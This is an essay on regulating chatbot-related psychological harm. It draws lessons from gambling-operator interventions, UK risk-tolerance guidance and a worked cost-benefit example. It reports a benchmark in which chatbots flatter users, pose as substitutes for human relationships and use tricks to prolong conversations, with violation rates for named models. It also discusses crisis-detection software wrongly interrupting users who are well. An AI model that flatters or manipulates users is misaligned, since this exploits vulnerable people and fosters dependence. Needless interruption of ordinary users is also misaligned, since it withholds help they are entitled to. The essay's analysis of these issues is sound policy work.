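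*The Impact of Personalized Feedback Interventions by a Gambling Operator* summarises the best evidence that intervention works, a randomised trial by Jonsson and colleagues. The researchers took 1,003 matched groups of three people from the top 0.5% of gamblers by spending. In each group, one person received a phone call about their gambling, another received a letter, and the third received neither. Over 12 weeks, expected losses, calculated from the bets people placed, fell by 29% after a call, 15% after a letter and 3% without contact.

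A later Swedish study found smaller benefits. *Motivational telephone intervention to risk gamblers by a state-owned gambling operator* (Hakansson, Franklin and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,420 gamblers who took a call with 1,504 whom the operator could not reach. Over the next four weeks, 10% of those who took the call set limits on their gambling, compared with 5% of the others, and 11% barred themselves from gambling for a time, compared with 8%. The difference in how many stopped gambling altogether was not statistically significant. The gamblers were not randomly assigned to the two groups, so those who took the call may have been readier to change.

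Dutch rules require more than a conversation with the player. Operators should normally block further deposits once a player has deposited €700 net in a month, or €300 for a young adult, according to *Measurement of effect on online gambling* (2026) by the Dutch regulator, Kansspelautoriteit. They can lift the block if the player can evidently afford the losses. Players who want a high spending limit must also have contact with the operator. This contact should bring them "back down to earth", according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Measures introduced to ensure better protection for online gamblers* (2024).

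After the Dutch gambling limits took effect in October 2024, the share of accounts losing more than €1,000 a month fell from 4% to 1.2%, according to the trade publication InterGame. The share of industry revenue from those losses fell from 73% to 23%. But some players may have spread their losses across several companies. CMS's *Netherlands issues first evaluation of online gambling rules* reports that limits were ineffective because they did not apply across different companies. Focus Gaming News' *Dutch gambling figures suggests protection measures may have hurt channeling* reports that about 91% of players used only legal sites, but only 53% of the money stayed there.

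A strict chatbot rule could have the same side effect. If one company cuts off a user, they can open an account with another or run a freely downloadable model that nobody monitors. British rules on the design of online slots suggest that a milder approach can avoid this. The Gambling Commission's *Assessment of online games design changes* found that stakes, spin speeds and session lengths all fell, with no sizeable shift to other games. But it found no significant change in players' ability to stop when they had meant to.

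Companies do not always carry out these duties well. In *What do they say they are doing?*, Lakew and Lindner (2025) scored the duty-of-care plans of 52 Swedish gambling operators from 0 to 4 and found a median of 1.94. Operators scored better for monitoring customers (2.67 on average) than for approaching them before trouble developed (1.62), and many plans put the responsibility on the gambler. Compliance was better where the rules were specific.

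The plans dated from 2020 and show only what companies promised, but evidence of how companies behave is no more encouraging. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* cites a study of gambling venues in which staff responded properly to only 7% of customers who showed signs of a problem. *Accessing Responsible Gambling Information from Casinos* describes a study in which researchers posed as customers and found that most casino operators did not meet their responsibilities. An official evaluation of several recent British policies should appear by the end of 2026, according to *Evaluation update* (Sutcliffe, 2026).

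Gambling regulation shows that a regulator can let adults choose a risky activity and still make the company look after them. It is a less useful guide to when a chatbot company should step in, because a large gambling loss is itself a harm and is easy to measure, whereas a long conversation may be harmless, for example if the user is a novelist working on a book.

### Four positions on what choice should change

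Those who think choice lowers the standard can cite HSE's higher risk limit for workers. Adults accept dangers to get things they value, and a company that had to protect its users as fully as a factory must protect its neighbours might make its product worse or more expensive. On this view, a regulator considering a chatbot safeguard should give each prevented injury less weight than if the victim had no choice.

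But as with the skydiver, choosing a product doesn't show that a person would turn down a cheap improvement. British practice also favours safety over cost. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a withdrawn guide for inspectors of major industrial hazards, covers how much a company should spend for each pound of safety benefit. It puts the minimum at one pound, because anything less would "imply a bias against safety", and mentions a suggested maximum of ten. A tenfold discount for choice would cut the minimum to ten pence.

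An economist might compare only the costs and benefits of a safeguard, ignoring whether use was voluntary. A mental breakdown is equally bad for someone who chose to use a chatbot and someone whose employer required it, so a safeguard that prevents it is worth the same in both cases. This approach is simple, and the regulator doesn't have to judge anyone's state of mind.

But a total doesn't show whether a few people face a very high risk. Suppose a chatbot causes 1,000 breakdowns a year among 10 million users, all of them among 5,000 people with emerging psychosis. The average user's annual risk is 1 in 10,000, but for those 5,000 people it is 1 in 5. A safeguard that cost slightly more than the breakdowns it prevented would still fail a pure comparison of costs and benefits. HSE objects to this method partly because it sets no upper limit on the risk to any one person.

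A more selective view is that choice lowers the standard only for users who are informed, competent and able to leave. This fits philosophical accounts of voluntary choice better than lowering the standard for everyone. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) lists the consent of those affected as one recognised test of whether a risk is acceptable, though the paper focuses on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

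The practical objection is that a company would have to study private conversations to work out which users meet these conditions, and it would make mistakes. A user's condition can also change, as Irwin's did. A company could avoid sorting users by making the safer version the default and letting informed adults switch parts of it off. Someone might still switch off a safeguard just as he starts to need it, so the company might delay the change by a day or two.

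The last position is that the provider should measure the harm from its chatbot, disclose what it finds and report serious incidents before anyone decides how much allowance to make for users' choice. If nobody knows how often a chatbot causes serious harm, users cannot give informed consent and regulators cannot weigh the harm against the benefits.

People may get hurt, though, while the company is still measuring. HSE warns of "paralysis by analysis", using the need for more information as an excuse to put off a decision. This risk is a reason to require cheap safeguards while the research is under way. The company would also be collecting the evidence that determines how strictly the regulator treats it. Koessler and colleagues raise a similar concern that risk limits for AI may give companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates. Independent audits of the company's evidence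 would help.

### A hypothetical safeguard

The following example is hypothetical, and all its figures are invented. A chatbot has 10 million users and causes one serious psychological harm per 10,000 users each year, or 1,000 cases. A safeguard costing $2 million a year would halve that number. If each case costs $100,000, counting treatment, lost earnings and suffering, the safeguard is worth:

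10,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/2 × $100,000 = $50 million a year

The decision then depends on how much weight the regulator gives to harm that users have supposedly chosen to risk.

| Weight given to harm to users | Value of preventing 500 cases | Should the company pay $2 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times, the highest factor in HSE's withdrawn guide | $500 million | Yes |
| Full weight | $50 million | Yes |
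| One-tenth, for voluntary use | $5 million | Yes |
| One-thousandth, for voluntary use | $50,000 | No |

A regulator would require the safeguard at any discount for voluntary use smaller than 25. HSE's limits might suggest a tenfold discount, which would still leave the safeguard required. Only a much larger discount, such as Starr's, would excuse the company from providing it.

Even with the thousandfold discount for voluntary risk, the safeguard is worth its cost if a few of the victims did not choose the risk. Suppose that 20 of the 500 people it protects, or 4%, are relatives, children, or adults who did not know about the danger. Preventing harm to them is worth $2 million at full weight, which covers the whole cost.

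The rate of harm is unknown, but the regulator would not need to know it exactly. If the harm is given full weight, this safeguard is worth its cost as long as the chatbot harms more than one user in 250,000 a year. If the harm is discounted tenfold, the threshold is one in 25,000. Good measurements would matter more for an expensive safeguard, or for one that might not work.

The value of $100,000 per case is another weak point. HSE explains that officials often price a non-fatal harm by how society rates it relative to the risk of death. People would probably disagree about how a month of delusion compares with a broken leg, let alone with death.

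The example so far assumes that the safeguard doesn't bother anyone, but it might interrupt ordinary conversations. At full weight, its benefit exceeds its cost by $48 million, or $4.80 for each of the 10 million users. If the interruptions reduced the chatbot's value to the average user by more than $4.80 a year, the safeguard would do more harm than good. With the tenfold discount, a reduction of just over 30 cents would be enough.

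This suggests a better way to respect users' choices than discounting harm because use is voluntary. A regulator can give the harm full weight and also count everything users would lose from a safeguard, including privacy, convenience and conversations they enjoy. This takes seriously an adult's preference for fewer interruptions without treating her breakdown as less important because she opened the app herself.

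### Matching each measure to a defect in the choice

A choice can be less than fully voluntary in different ways, so no single safeguard will fix every problem. The table lists five common safeguards and the problems each one addresses.

| Measure | Defect it can repair | Problem it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | The user does not know about the danger | She may know and still be unable to stop |
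| Easy exit | The user wants to stop but finds it hard | She may have nobody else to talk to |
| Crisis response | The user's judgment has temporarily failed | Dependence can grow without a crisis |
| Design limits | The product flatters or pressures the user | The company may find a new tactic |
| Incident reporting | Nobody knows how common the harm is | It comes too late for the people already hurt |

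A warning works best when the user can still act on it. Oduro recommends that chatbots describe their mental health risks and the signs of dependence during emotionally heavy exchanges, not just once. Timing matters because people would learn to ignore warnings that appeared too often.

A company could make it easy to leave by letting users set their own time limits and by not having the chatbot argue when they say goodbye. Gambling law goes further. Lakew and Lindner explain that Swedish operators must support a national scheme that lets people bar themselves from gambling with every licensed company at once. With a similar register for chatbots, people who barred themselves could not quit one companion app and then join another. The register would have to cover only companionship, since many people need a chatbot for work.

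A crisis response needs to cover more than suicide. Oduro would require chatbots to recognise signs of psychosis as well, make the conversation less intense and help the user reach a person. That might have helped Irwin, whose reported crisis began with physics. But the software will sometimes interrupt people who are well. If it wrongly flagged one user in 2,500, a company with 10 million users would interrupt 4,000 of them. British gambling rules deal with this by requiring a person to review automated decisions about customers and letting customers contest them.

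Design limits are useful when the product itself weakens the user's choice. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sets out a code under which chatbots should not flatter users, present themselves as a replacement for human relationships, or use tricks to prolong conversations. An informed adult can override these defaults, for example by asking for role-play. The researchers then tested 26 models on 969 opening messages, some written by real users and the rest adapted from real messages.

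xAI's models improved most. Grok-3 broke the code in 67.3% of the checks, and Grok-4.7, released 19 months later, did so in 13.8%. Anthropic's Claude Opus models hardly changed between February and September 2026, going from 30.8% to 28.6%. The test used messages likely to provoke a violation, so these rates do not describe everyday use, and it did not measure harm. It does show that a regulator could write such limits precisely enough to test, and that at least one company has come much closer to meeting them.

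Rates rose in longer conversations, where dependence and delusion tend to develop. A regulator who tested only first replies would therefore miss some of the most important behaviour.

Incident reporting can provide information that individual users cannot get for themselves. Oduro wants companies to report how often they detect a crisis, how often the software makes a mistake, and how long it takes to pass someone to human help. However, a company that looks harder for crises will find more of them and appear more dangerous. British gambling operators have to compare the number of customers they contact with published rates of problem gambling, which can reveal when a company is finding suspiciously few. Chatbot regulators would first need an independent survey to establish a comparable rate.

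None of these measures gives a lonely person a friend or shortens the wait for a therapist. Until she has other support, her choice to keep using the chatbot is not a good reason for the regulator to lower the standard.
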